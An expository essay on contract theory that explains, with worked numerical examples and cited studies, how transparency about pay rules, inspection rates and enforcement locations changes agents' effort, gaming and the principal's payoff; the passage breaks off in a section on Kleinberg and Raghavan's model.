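# Incentives under a known algorithm: how transparency about a decision rule changes effort and the principal's payoff

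## What does it mean for an agent to know the rule?

In economics, a principal wants some work done and an agent does it, as with an employer and an employee or a client and a lawyer. The principal usually cannot observe the agent's effort, a problem economists call hidden action or moral hazard. The common remedy is to reward something visible, such as sales or an exam mark. A decision rule is a fixed mapping from such visible data to a payment, a score, an acceptance or a check. Lenders use these rules to judge borrowers and ride-hailing platforms use them to set drivers' pay, often through algorithms whose details they don't disclose.

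Agents choose their effort based on what they believe the rule will do for them, while the principal's costs depend on what the rule actually does. Most of the classical theory covers the case where agents' beliefs about the rule are correct. This case has to come first because the effect of hiding a rule can only be understood by comparison with it.

Adam Smith argued that sharecropping gave tenants too little incentive to improve the land, according to *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) attributes the formal model of this incentive problem to Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) and Grossman and Hart's *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983).

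### The basic model

An agent decides whether to work on a project. Working costs the agent c, measured in money. The project succeeds with probability p₁ if the agent works and with a lower probability p₀ otherwise. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds. It can pay a bonus b after a success but cannot fine the agent after a failure, a restriction called limited liability. The principal first announces the bonus and commits to paying it, and then the agent chooses whether to work. For now, both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average amounts.

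An agent who works expects p₁b − c. An agent who shirks expects p₀b, since projects sometimes succeed anyway. Working is at least as good when

p₁b − c ≥ p₀b,

so the smallest bonus that induces work is

b = c/(p₁ − p₀).

At exactly this bonus the agent is indifferent between working and shirking, and by convention an indifferent agent works. A slightly larger bonus would make the agent strictly prefer working, so the convention matters little. Paying anything after a failure would only lower the principal's payoff, because shirkers fail more often than workers do.

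Suppose effort costs the agent c = 1 and raises the probability of success from p₀ = 0.4 to p₁ = 0.8, and a success is worth 10 to the principal. The smallest bonus that induces effort is 1/(0.8 − 0.4) = 2.5. The agent collects it with probability 0.8, so expected pay is 2. Half of that covers the cost of effort, and the remaining 1 is rent, the expected pay above that cost. The principal keeps 0.8 × (10 − 2.5) = 6. Without a bonus it would get 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it prefers to pay. This calculation is a simple case of Grossman and Hart's method, which finds the cheapest way to bring about each action and then compares the results. They showed that for a broad class of preferences the first step is a convex programming problem, in which any local best is also the overall best.

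The agent earns this rent because an agent who shirks still gets the bonus with probability 0.4, which is worth 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. A contract that induces work must leave the agent at least as well off. Fines would remove the rent. Suppose the principal could pay 1.5 after a success and charge the agent 1 after a failure. The gap in pay between success and failure is still 2.5, so the agent still works, but expected pay falls to 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 and the principal's payoff rises to 7.

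The inability to fine therefore moves 1 from the principal to the agent, which by itself wastes nothing. In Di Tillio's textbook chapter *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, a wage floor of 100 euros likewise costs a firm 75 in profit and gives its manager 75 more. Waste arises when the principal decides that effort is too expensive to pay for. In our example, effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 at a cost of 1, so it is worthwhile whenever a success is worth more than 2.5. But the principal must pay 2 for it, which is worthwhile only if a success is worth at least 5. If a success is worth between 2.5 and 5, the agent makes no effort, even though the effort would be worth more than it costs.

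### Incentives against insurance

Holmström studied a different problem with hidden action. His agents are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower income if it were certain. A fixed wage protects them completely from risk but gives them no reason to work. A bonus motivates them, but they want compensation because it makes their income depend partly on luck. The best available contract gives up some insurance for some incentive, and under his assumptions it is strictly worse than what the parties could achieve if effort were visible.

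In this example, the probabilities are the same as above, but the agent values pay at its square root, effort lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit, and another job offers the agent 2 units. If the principal could see effort, it would pay a flat 9, since √9 − 1 = 2. When effort is hidden, the cheapest contract pays 12.25 after a success and 1 after a failure, which averages 10. The principal pays 1 more on average than if it could see effort, but the agent is no better off because the extra money only offsets the risk. Di Tillio contrasts this risk premium, which benefits nobody, with the rent under limited liability, which is a transfer to the worker.

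The loss can also take the form of lower effort. In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. When effort is visible, the best contract pays a flat amount and the repairman's effort is 1. When effort is hidden, the best contract pays more the longer the machine lasts, and his effort is only one half.

### The bonus expected and the bonus due

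None of this required an account of what the agent knows, for a reason Holmström (2016) gives in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. When the two sides sign the contract, they have the same information, including each other's preferences and the probability of each result at each level of effort. The agent knows the contract's terms, and the principal can predict how the agent will respond.

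The bonus the agent expects may differ from the bonus actually due. In the example, the agent works if it expects a bonus of at least 2.5, and the principal then earns 0.8 × (10 − the bonus due). If the agent expects 2.5 but only 1 is due, the principal earns 7.2 on average and the agent loses 0.2. Errors in the other direction hurt the principal. If 2.5 is due but the agent expects only 2, the agent does not work. The project still succeeds with probability 0.4, and the principal then owes the full bonus, so its average payoff is 0.4 × 7.5 = 3. It would have earned 4 by offering no bonus.

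Field evidence supports the idea that effort follows the rule as agents perceive it. It is fairly well established that people respond to performance pay. In a study by Edward Lazear, reviewed by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, output per worker rose by 44 percent after an auto-glass company moved from fixed pay to piece rates. About half the increase came from the average worker producing more, and the rest from the company attracting more productive people. That change altered the pay itself, whereas *The Role of Communication of Performance Schemes* isolates perception. The experimenters reminded experienced team managers in a large firm of the piece rate at the start of the shift, without changing the incentive scheme. The reminder conveyed no new material information, yet performance changed. According to an earlier version, *The Role of Salience in Performance Schemes*, quantity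 rose, quality fell and the managers earned more. (The drop in quality is an example of the problem of agents dividing their effort among several tasks.) The managers already had access to the rule, so the experiment is about attention. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a model in which the written contract alone determines effort.

### Five states of knowledge

"Knowing the rule" covers several situations that have different consequences for effort.

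A salesperson with a published commission table has the fullest knowledge of a rule, because they can work out what any sale would earn them or a colleague. The agent in the basic model has the same knowledge. Publishing a contract does not guarantee this, since the agent must also be able to work out what the contract implies. Dütting and colleagues point out that optimal contracts are often hard to interpret, and that some pay less for a better result.

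An agent can know a rule without knowing the outcome of a random draw within it. A tram passenger, for example, may know how often inspectors check tickets without knowing whether they will board today. If the operator keeps to its announced frequency, the passenger's estimate of the odds is correct, and only today's outcome is uncertain. Pay can be random in the same way. If each success pays 5 or nothing with equal probability, instead of a sure 2.5, the average is the same, so a risk-neutral agent works just as hard. A risk-averse agent values the gamble less, and according to Holmström, one consequence of the basic model is that the principal should not add such randomness to pay.

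Other agents get only a summary, though a truthful one. A ride-hailing driver may see statistics on what drivers earn without learning how the platform sets the fare for each trip. Haupt and Hitzig (2023) formalize this idea in *Opaque Contracts*. The principal tells a group of agents how payments will be distributed among them, and the payments it then makes must match that description. It does not have to say who will get which payment. A firm could announce that half of its successful employees will receive 1 and half will receive 4. Employees who take the statement at face value expect 2.5 if they succeed, so they work, even those the firm has already decided to pay 1.

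A loan applicant often has no official description of the rule and has to infer it from past cases. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models applicants who observe a sample of other people, such as friends, and the lender's decision on each. They estimate the lender's rule from these cases and adjust their applications to the estimate. The paper also mentions a real attempt on a larger scale, in which a German data-donation platform gathered samples from the public to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA.

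Agents at the far end know nothing about the rule, but they may still try to respond to it. Holmström saw this in his first job, as a corporate planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. He visited factories to collect data for a planning model that would advise headquarters on investment. Nobody at the factories could tell what the model rewarded, but the staff wanted to know which numbers to put into his "black box" so that their own plans would get enough money. They supplied data slowly and hesitantly, and he came to worry about gaming, which is effort that improves the measured result without improving what the principal values.

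A rule is transparent if agents know its consequences for them when they choose their effort, and opaque if they are still uncertain about those consequences. The salesperson therefore faces a transparent rule, while the tram passenger faces an opaque one even though the operator has published it. It also matters whether agents' beliefs are right on average. Employees who hear a truthful summary are right on average, so a principal with identical employees cannot lead them all to expect 2.5 and then pay each 1. Applicants who extrapolate from a few friends can be wrong as a group, and people with no information can be wrong by any amount.

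### Two measures of opacity

Haupt and Hitzig define the value of opacity as the principal's best payoff with an opaque contract minus its best payoff with a transparent one. In the running example, this value is zero. The best transparent contract yields 6. If an opaque contract must be described truthfully, the principal has to promise at least 2.5 on average to get anyone to work, and then pays that average, so its best payoff is also 6. Under a truthfulness requirement, opacity can benefit the principal only if something breaks this equality, such as a difference between agents that matters to the principal.

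The price of opacity, which Ghalme and colleagues introduced, belongs to strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features in order to be accepted. Write f for the lender's rule and f̂ for the applicants' estimate of it. The price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where the first term is the share of applicants the lender misjudges when they respond to their estimate, and the second is the share it misjudges when they respond to the published rule. If a lender gets 16 applicants in 100 wrong with a secret rule and 10 in 100 wrong with the same rule in the open, the price of opacity is 6 percentage points.

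A positive value of opacity is a reason to hide the rule, whereas a positive price of opacity is a reason to publish it. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases with a negative price, in which the applicants' mistakes happened to correct the lender's. The two quantities also differ in that Haupt and Hitzig let the principal choose the best contract for each regime, while Ghalme and colleagues hold the classifier fixed and vary only what people know about it. A lender that could redesign its rule for secrecy might therefore do better than the price of opacity suggests.

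### Two senses of "nondiscriminatory"

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, call a contract nondiscriminatory if it promises the same payment to every agent whom it induces to work. Their examples are the standard hourly rates of chains such as McDonald's and the equal pay of Suma Wholefoods, a British workers' co-operative. The requirement can be costly when agents differ. If a second worker, whose effort costs 1.2, has a separate but otherwise identical project, that worker needs a bonus of 1.2/0.4 = 3. Under equal pay, the first worker must also receive 3, which raises the first worker's rent from 1 to 1.4.

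The term can also mean that the principal applies one rule to everybody, as the lender in Ghalme and colleagues' paper does when it runs every applicant through the same classifier. A single rule need not produce equal results, or even give people equal reasons to make an effort. An employer that offers both workers a bonus of 2.5 applies one rule, but only the worker with the lower cost has a reason to respond to it.

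## What should the principal announce about its checks?

In the basic model, the principal rewards a visible result. Often no such result exists when the wage is due, so the principal has to check effort directly, as an employer does with spot inspections or a tax office with audits. Checks cost money, so most agents go unchecked most of the time, and their effort depends on how likely they think a check is. The principal can shape that belief by announcing how often it will check, where it will check, or both.

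### The value of committing to a rate

In this example, an agent's work is worth 10 to the principal and costs the agent 1. Shirking produces nothing, but the principal discovers this only long after paying a wage of 4. Before paying, the principal can check on the agent at a cost of 1, and the agent forfeits the wage if caught shirking. The table gives the principal's payoff first and the agent's second.

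| | Agent works | Agent shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Principal checks | 5, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Principal does not check | 6, 3 | −4, 4 |

Economists call this an inspection game. Suppose first that the principal makes no commitment and both sides choose at the same time. If the agent always works, the principal saves money by never checking. But if the principal never checks, the agent shirks, and checking becomes worthwhile again. So in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, both must be unpredictable.

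Let q be the probability of a check. The agent gets 3 from working and 4(1 − q) from shirking, so it is indifferent when q = 1/4. If the agent shirks with probability s, the principal gets 5(1 − s) − s = 5 − 6s from checking and 6(1 − s) − 4s = 6 − 10s from not checking. These are equal when s = 1/4. So the principal checks a quarter of the time, the agent shirks a quarter of the time, and the principal earns 3.5 on average.

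If the principal announces a checking rate just above 1/4 and commits to it, the agent is strictly better off working and stops shirking. The principal then earns 6 minus the cost of its checks, or about 5.75. It checks about as often as before, but it recovers the quarter of its output that it used to lose to shirking, worth 2.5, and no longer saves 0.25 in forfeited wages. The agent gets 3 in both cases, so the principal gains 2.25 without making the agent worse off.

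Without commitment, each side's rate of checking or shirking depends only on the other side's payoffs. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes this general property of the game. The equilibrium rate of inspection is g/p, where g is what a person gains by breaking the rule and p is the penalty. Here g is the saved effort of 1 and p is the lost wage of 4, so the principal checks 1/4 of the time. If the work becomes harder and costs the agent 2, the checking rate rises to 1/2 but the agent shirks no more often. If the cost of a check rises to 2, the principal still checks 1/4 of the time, but the agent now shirks half the time and the principal's payoff drops to 1. A committed principal would still earn about 5.5 with these more expensive checks. In this example, doubling the cost of a check also doubles the value of commitment, from 2.25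 to 4.5.

Researchers have used inspection games to study arms control, tax audits and fare evasion, and they call an inspector who commits first a leader. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a handbook survey, describes leadership as a natural fit for these problems. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections that can raise false alarms. It starts with an inspector who tells the inspected party its procedures in advance, and under reasonable assumptions that party then complies. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of fare inspections, describes the same order of moves in TRUST (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems), a scheduling system for public transport. Inspectors commit to a random pattern of patrols, and passengers then decide whether to pay.

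### Keeping to the announced rate

Once everyone works, checks catch no one but still cost 1 each, so the principal could raise its payoff from 5.75 to 6 by quietly stopping them. Agents who foresee this will not believe the announcement, and the principal's payoff will fall back to 3.5.

An automated rule can remove the temptation to skip checks, but only if nobody can override it and agents know this. Suppose software picks the agents to check and sends out inspectors at a rate of 0.3. If a manager can cancel checks, the actual rate is 0.3 multiplied by the share that go ahead. Agents keep working as long as that rate is at least 0.25, so the manager can cancel up to one check in six. But because the workforce looks perfectly honest, the manager has just as much reason to cancel checks beyond that limit.

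Agents also have to know the rate itself. If the principal fixed it in secret, the temptation would arise earlier, when the principal chose the rate. Whenever agents expected a rate high enough to make them work, the principal could save money by secretly choosing a lower one, since this wouldn't change their behaviour. Agents would anticipate this.

Reputation can sometimes replace a binding rule. Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, argue that a city will keep to its announced enforcement policy because drivers who discover a breach will stop believing its announcements. This depends on somebody discovering the breach, which is hard when the policy is random because a week without checks may be a breach or just chance.

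Committing first is less attractive when the principal can see a violation before deciding how to respond. *Commitment versus Flexibility* analyses games in which the offender moves first and the enforcer responds to what it has observed. Avenhaus and colleagues had dismissed that order of moves because an offender cannot credibly commit to breaking the law. When the agent's action is hidden, the principal learns about shirking only by checking, so this drawback of committing first does not arise.

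### Revealing where the checks fall

A principal that has announced how many checks it will make can still choose whether to reveal where they will be. Lazear (2006) studied this choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, using speeding drivers as a metaphor for students facing an exam.

Suppose the police have 20 patrols for 100 miles of road. Each patrol covers one mile, and drivers caught speeding there are fined 10. If the locations are secret, a driver who speeds on any mile has a 0.2 chance of being caught, so the expected fine is 2. If speeding on a mile is worth only 1 to drivers, nobody speeds. Revealing the locations would then be a mistake, because drivers would speed on the 80 miles without patrols.

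When speeding is worth 3 per mile, the expected fine of 2 deters nobody, so drivers speed on all 100 miles if the police keep patrol locations secret. If the police reveal the locations, drivers at least stop speeding on the 20 patrolled miles, where they would face a certain fine of 10. That fine is higher than necessary, since an expected fine of 3 would have been enough to deter them.

The police can use this slack. They announce a zone that covers two thirds of the road, put all 20 patrols inside it and keep the exact spots secret. The risk inside the zone is 20/66.7 = 0.3, and the expected fine is 3, which just matches the gain from speeding. Drivers now obey the limit on about 67 miles. (As before, indifferent agents do what the principal wants.)

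If speeding is worth v per mile to drivers, the patrols can deter it on 200/v miles, up to the full 100. Keeping the patrol locations completely secret is best when v is at most 2. As v rises above 2, the zone the patrols can protect shrinks. Revealing their exact locations is best only at v = 10, where only the certainty of a fine deters speeding.

Lazear's main concern was high-stakes testing. Critics say such tests lead teachers and students to ignore whatever the test leaves out, while defenders reply that learning the tested material is better than learning nothing. In Lazear's analysis, the right policy depends on how hard it is for students to learn. For those who find it hard, he recommends announcing exactly what the test will require, since a small chance of a question on each topic would not get them to study any. Students who learn easily resemble the drivers for whom speeding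 is worth 1, and keeping the questions secret can make them study the whole syllabus.

### The concave envelope

The zone came from a general method. Draw a graph with the risk r that people think they face on the horizontal axis and the share F(r) who then obey on the vertical axis. Suppose the principal has enough resources for an average risk of μ. It can expose a share w of people to a higher risk, r_H, and the rest to a lower one, r_L, as long as

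w·r_H + (1 − w)·r_L = μ.

The share who obey is then w·F(r_H) + (1 − w)·F(r_L). On the graph, this is the height at μ of the line joining the two points on the curve. The principal should choose the pair of points whose line is highest at μ. Repeating this for every μ traces out the concave envelope of F, the smallest concave function that never falls below F.

When speeding is worth 3, F is 0 for risks below 0.3 and 1 for risks of 0.3 or more. The best line runs from (0, 0) to (0.3, 1), and its height at 0.2 is two thirds, the share of the road that the zone protected. When speeding is worth 1, F jumps to 1 at a risk of 0.1, so an even risk of 0.2 deters everyone and no line can improve on it. Announcing locations cannot help if F is concave, meaning that each extra bit of risk deters fewer people than the last. The envelope is then F itself, and the principal should spread its checks evenly.

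Lazear's zones leave the rest of the road unpatrolled, and Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, point out that this can be wasteful. Suppose half the drivers value speeding at 1 and half at 3. A risk of 0.1 deters the first group and a risk of 0.3 deters everybody. Spreading the patrols evenly gives a risk of 0.2, which deters only half the drivers. The two-thirds zone with no patrols outside it achieves 67 percent compliance. It is better to patrol half the road at 0.3, which takes 15 patrols, and the other half at 0.1, which takes the remaining 5. All drivers obey on the first stretch and half obey on the second, so average compliance is 75 percent.

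Two levels of risk are always enough, because two points define a line. Eeckhout and colleagues use "crackdown" to mean applying the higher level to a group that is no different from the rest and announcing this to the group beforehand. In their example, half of 100 citizens would commit a crime unless they were certain to be checked. If the police spread 50 checks at random, all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. If the police instead check every brown-eyed citizen and no blue-eyed one, and eye colour is unrelated to criminality, only 25 do. A nondiscriminatory scheme, with one rule for everybody, would double the crime rate here. The crackdown works only because people cannot easily move into the unchecked group, in this case by changing their eye colour.

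The principal may be able to change behaviour without moving its inspectors. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) develops the general theory of how to influence people through information alone. Hernández and Neeman apply it to a driver who parks illegally unless she thinks the chance of a fine is at least one third. An inspector is nearby a quarter of the time. If the city says nothing, she always parks illegally. If it always reveals whether an inspector is near, she obeys a quarter of the time.

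Under the best policy, the city announces a high risk whenever an inspector is near and, at random, in two thirds of the cases when none is. The driver hears the warning with probability 1/4 + (3/4 × 2/3) = 3/4. An inspector is near in a third of those cases, which is just enough to deter her, so she obeys three quarters of the time. She knows the policy and her estimates are right on average, as are those of employees who hear a truthful summary of pay. If the city gave the warning every time, it would tell her nothing, and her estimate would return to one quarter, which is too low to deter her.

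Without a warning, the driver knows no inspector is near and parks freely. Hernández and Neeman see this as an argument for open pauses in enforcement. They note a widespread belief in Tel Aviv that the city ignores parking violations from Friday evening to Saturday evening.

All of this depends on the shape of F. Hernández and Neeman expect it to be S-shaped, so that small risks deter hardly anyone and risks in a middle range deter many. F has that shape if the risk at which people give up illegal parking has a bell-shaped distribution. In an experiment by Holt and Laury, the share of people who chose the safer of two gambles rose in an S-shape as the chance of a bad result increased. Policing experiments fit the S-shape more loosely. Doubling police patrols had almost no measurable effect on street crime in Kansas City, while doubling them in small crime hot spots in Minneapolis cut total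 crime by 6 to 13 percent. These results are compatible with a critical level of policing below which it has little effect, but two experiments that each doubled patrols are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The Kansas City area may also have been too large for the effect to show.

### Announced radar checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on highways in the Belgian province of East Flanders, using police records from 2000 to mid-2003. The police had two radar machines for five stretches of highway, each roughly 30 to 40 kilometres long. They announced some checks through newspapers, radio, the internet, shops and restaurants. They gave the stretch and a six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic, the exact spot or how long the machine would be there. They also ran unannounced checks. This design closely resembles the zone in the road example, with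 a public area of high risk, secret locations inside it and some patrols elsewhere.

On announced stretches, the machine ran for about three of the six hours and covered one of two directions, so a driver's risk of being checked was about 3/6 × 1/2 = 0.25. To estimate the risk on days without an announcement, Eeckhout and colleagues modelled how often and for how long the police checked. They estimated the average risk on the A10 highway at 20 percent with an announcement and 0.8 percent without one. On the A14, the figures were 24 percent and 1.7 percent.

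They then compared the speeding rates of 5.6 million passing vehicles under the two conditions. The comparison is fair only if the police did not announce checks at times when drivers were unusually likely to speed or to slow down. There is good evidence that this condition held. The police fixed the schedule at least a month ahead, so they could not react to the weather or traffic, and they rotated the announcements fairly mechanically. A road's speeding rate on unannounced days did not predict its announcements. Some estimates also adjust for traffic density, visibility, rush hours, holidays, and the day, month and year.

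Announcements reduced speeding by 5 to 15.5 percent on the A10 and by 8 to 19 percent on the A14, depending on the statistical model. With the adjustments, the A14 range narrows to 8 to 10 percent. On the R4, a short road with little traffic in the data, the adjusted estimates were 2 to 4 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the police's standard for issuing a ticket, only 3 to 5 percent of vehicles were speeding in the first place. Drivers respond to announced risk, but most speeders are hard to deter. Fewer than one in five slowed down when the risk rose more than tenfold.

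The theory also predicts that police with more resources should enlarge the heavily patrolled area and leave the two levels of risk unchanged. In the example with two kinds of driver, a twenty-first patrol would let the police raise the risk on five more miles from 0.1 to 0.3. In Belgium, the binding limit was the number of tickets the police had money to process, and it rose for reasons unrelated to speeding. They issued 33,951 tickets in 2000 and 78,136 in 2002. As the theory predicts, announced checks increased from 66 to 337, while the risk during an announced check on the A14 hardly changed (26 percent in 2000 and 24 percent in 2002). The unannounced risk on the A14 fits less well, since it roughly doubled from 1.1 to 2.4 percent, though it stayed far below the announced one.

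Because the two levels should stay fixed, the slope of the line between them gives the effect of extra resources. Eeckhout and colleagues calculate that 10,000 more tickets would deter about 4,000 speeders, a rough average of estimates that range from about 760 to 10,300 across roads and models. They estimate that those tickets would cost $5,670 in processing and drivers' time and save an expected 0.00083 lives. The benefit of the last ticket therefore equals its cost if society values a life at about $6.8 million, which was within the range that economists commonly used.

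The data cannot show that crackdowns work better than an even spread of checks, because that depends on how drivers would behave at risks between the two levels the police tried. Eeckhout and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test of the curve's shape. They infer from the police's behaviour, which matches the theory, that the shape makes crackdowns the better choice. A police force might also announce checks for other reasons. In the theory, it could watch one stretch heavily forever, but Eeckhout and colleagues suggest that the Belgian police rotate their announcements to share the burden fairly.

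### When people misjudge the risk

So far, agents have estimated their risk correctly. If they underestimate it, a rate that only just deters them is dangerous. In the inspection game, suppose the principal checks at a rate of 0.26 but agents believe the rate is 0.21. They all shirk, so the principal gets no output, pays the wage to the 74 percent of agents it does not check, and loses 3.22 on average. A rate of one third is much safer because it deters even agents who underestimate it by up to a quarter, and the principal still earns 5.67, only 0.08 less than at a rate of one quarter. When a check is cheap relative to the work it protects, a principal that doubts its agents' judgment should check somewhat more often than it would need to if they estimated their risk correctly.

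Agents' errors about the rate can also help the principal. If they believe it is above 1/4 when it is really zero, they work and the principal earns the full 6. Some criminologists think crackdowns work this way, because a show of force leads people to overestimate the risk after the police have left. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman recommended following well-publicised crackdowns with secret "backdowns", but warned that the bluff could stop working if the police used it too often. Eeckhout and colleagues looked for a related effect, in which an announcement for one road reminds drivers everywhere of the police, but they found no drop in speeding on the other roads.

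People also learn where enforcement is, and some can avoid it. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* summarises an experiment with drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India, that shows the value of surprise in that case. Drunk drivers had been able to drive around the checkpoints. When the police randomly varied the location and frequency of checks, without official announcements, drivers found it hard to predict where they would meet one. Night-time accidents fell by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent.

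The Rajasthan and Belgian results seem to conflict because the drivers had different options. In Belgium, avoiding an announced stretch of highway meant taking country roads with lower speed limits and traffic lights, which took longer than slowing down. A drunk driver in Rajasthan could avoid a known checkpoint by taking a detour. Announcing locations is useful when people cannot easily go elsewhere, but otherwise it mainly helps them escape the checks.

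Where the principal should check also depends on how quickly people notice a change. If they are slow to notice, the principal can concentrate its checks on the worst places and catch many offenders before they adapt. If they notice quickly and can move, the principal does better to keep varying the places. The evidence on how fast people learn about enforcement is limited and mixed. Some crackdowns reduce crime long after they end, while others quickly lose their effect.

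Avoidance can also mislead the principal. Uniformed ticket inspectors make passengers more aware of the risk, but fare evaders can see and avoid them. *Visible or Covert?* cites a warning by Egu and Bonnel (2020) that records from visible inspections may therefore understate fare evasion. An operator that based its checking rate on those records would set it too low.

### When partial commitment is safer

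In the inspection game, any weakening of the commitment hurts the principal. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) describes a case, involving communication rather than effort, in which partial commitment is safer than full commitment. An agent has information that the principal needs and sends it a message that nobody can verify. Sending the message does not in itself lower the agent's payoff. The agent wants the same outcome whatever the truth is, as when every insurance applicant wants a low premium. The principal sets a plan for how it will act on each message. With some probability the plan binds, and otherwise the principal reads the message and does what it thinks best. Iakovlev mainly interprets this as a system in which an algorithm decides some cases and a human decides the rest.

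Under full commitment, agents reveal information only if every message they use gives them the same payoff, because otherwise they would all send the one with the highest payoff. But indifferent agents have no incentive to tell the truth. They might choose their messages at random, which would leave the principal no better off than if it hadn't asked. Iakovlev judges each arrangement by its worst equilibrium, and by that standard full commitment has no value to the principal.

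A little algebra shows how discretion helps. Suppose the agent is either a low or a high type, and the principal picks an action between 0 and 1, which is also the agent's payoff. The plan binds half the time and prescribes 0 after the message "low" and 1 after "high". When the principal has discretion, it chooses a higher action the more confident it is that the agent is a high type, and it chooses 0 or 1 only if it is certain. Call its discretionary actions after the two messages a_low and a_high. The messages pay equally well if

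½ × 0 + ½ × a_low = ½ × 1 + ½ × a_high,

which means a_low − a_high = 1. This is possible only if a_low is 1 and a_high is 0, so the principal must be certain of the agent's type after either message. The agent therefore reveals everything, though with the labels reversed, since high types say "low" and low types say "high". (Iakovlev excludes equilibria in which all agents always send the same message, because no arrangement of this kind can prevent them.)

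The drawback is that the plan takes the wrong action whenever it binds. Iakovlev shows that the principal can make this loss as small as it likes by redesigning the plan so that it binds in nearly all cases, but the principal must keep some chance of discretion. The guarantee can still be modest. In his example of an insurer facing applicants with three levels of risk, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 without communication and 0.23 under the best guarantee. Full commitment could yield 0.27, but only if applicants cooperate.

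Discretion has no such benefit in the inspection game, where it would only let the manager skip checks. If the manager commits to a checking rate above 1/4, working is strictly better for the agent than shirking, so there is no bad equilibrium for discretion to remove.

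## What do agents do with a rule they know?

A spot check shows the principal whether an agent is working. Most rules use a less direct measure, such as a test mark, a sales figure or a credit record, and agents who know the rule can often improve the measure without doing what the principal wants. Knowing a rule therefore affects what agents work on as well as how hard they work.

### When the principal can measure only some of the work

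In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied agents who divide their effort among several tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents objected that untested skills such as creative thinking would suffer.

Both effects can occur at once, and the best bonus has to balance them. Suppose an extra hour on tested material is worth B₁ to the school and an extra hour on everything else is worth B₂. Each hour that the bonus adds to tested material takes d hours away from the rest. For a risk-neutral teacher, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus, expressed per hour of tested teaching, reduces to

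B₁ − d·B₂.

If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and d is one half, the school should pay 4 per hour, although the hour is worth 10. If teachers simply move hours from one kind of teaching to the other, d is 1 and the formula gives −2. The school would want to penalise good results, but teachers can easily lower their pupils' scores to escape a penalty, so the school's best option is a flat salary. Risk aversion reduces the bonus further.

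A flat salary makes sense only if teachers do some work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point. Within that limit, employees on fixed pay don't mind how they divide their time, so they follow the employer's wishes. Even a small bonus for one task can make them care about the division. In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. If careless work is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is risk-neutral. In the one-task model, a fixed price produces no effort.

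If the principal can measure both tasks, but one of them only roughly, it can be best to reward both weakly. An agent who can shift time freely will abandon whichever task pays less per hour, so both must pay the same. A strong reward for the roughly measured task would make a risk-averse agent's income depend heavily on luck. The principal therefore keeps that reward low, and the other has to match it.

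Some business practices fit this account. Holmström and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has reason to protect it, whereas a manager on commission might run it down. These patterns are only correlations. The reminder experiment with team managers is more direct evidence of the trade-off, since quantity rose and quality fell.

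### Study or copying

Test scores don't reflect the untested part of a teacher's work. In other settings, both useful work and gaming raise the measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a principal can choose a rule that makes useful work a better way to score well than gaming.

Take a student whose grade combines a test and homework. An hour of study adds 2 test points and 1 homework point. An hour of copying answers adds 3 homework points and teaches the student nothing. The teacher sees only the two marks and gives the test a weight of w and homework a weight of 1 − w. An hour of study then adds 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w to the grade, and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − w). Study is at least as good when

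1 + w ≥ 3 − 3w,

which means that w must be at least 1/2. If the teacher announces a weight of 0.4, an hour of copying is worth 1.8 and an hour of study only 1.4, so the student spends every hour copying. At 0.6, study is worth 1.6 and copying 1.2, and the student only studies.

Now suppose the student can also cheat on the test. The table shows how the teacher's options depend on the number of test points an hour of cheating adds.

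| Test points per hour of cheating | Time needed to match an hour of study by cheating and copying | Test weights that induce study |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 48 + 20 = 68 minutes | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| 3 | 40 + 20 = 60 minutes | exactly 1/2 |
| 4 | 30 + 20 = 50 minutes | none |

In the top row, cheating raises the test mark faster than studying does, and copying raises the homework mark faster. Studying can still be the student's best choice because it raises both marks at once, as long as the teacher balances the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a site that ranks businesses by ratings and number of visitors. The owner can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both figures.

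In the bottom row, the student can replace an hour of study with 30 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and get the same marks in 10 minutes less, whatever weights are chosen.

### Which efforts a rule can induce

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general model has any number of activities and visible measures, which they call features. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the activities. Each feature rises with the effort that goes into it, possibly at a diminishing rate. The principal can use any monotone rule, meaning one that never lowers an agent's score when all the features improve.

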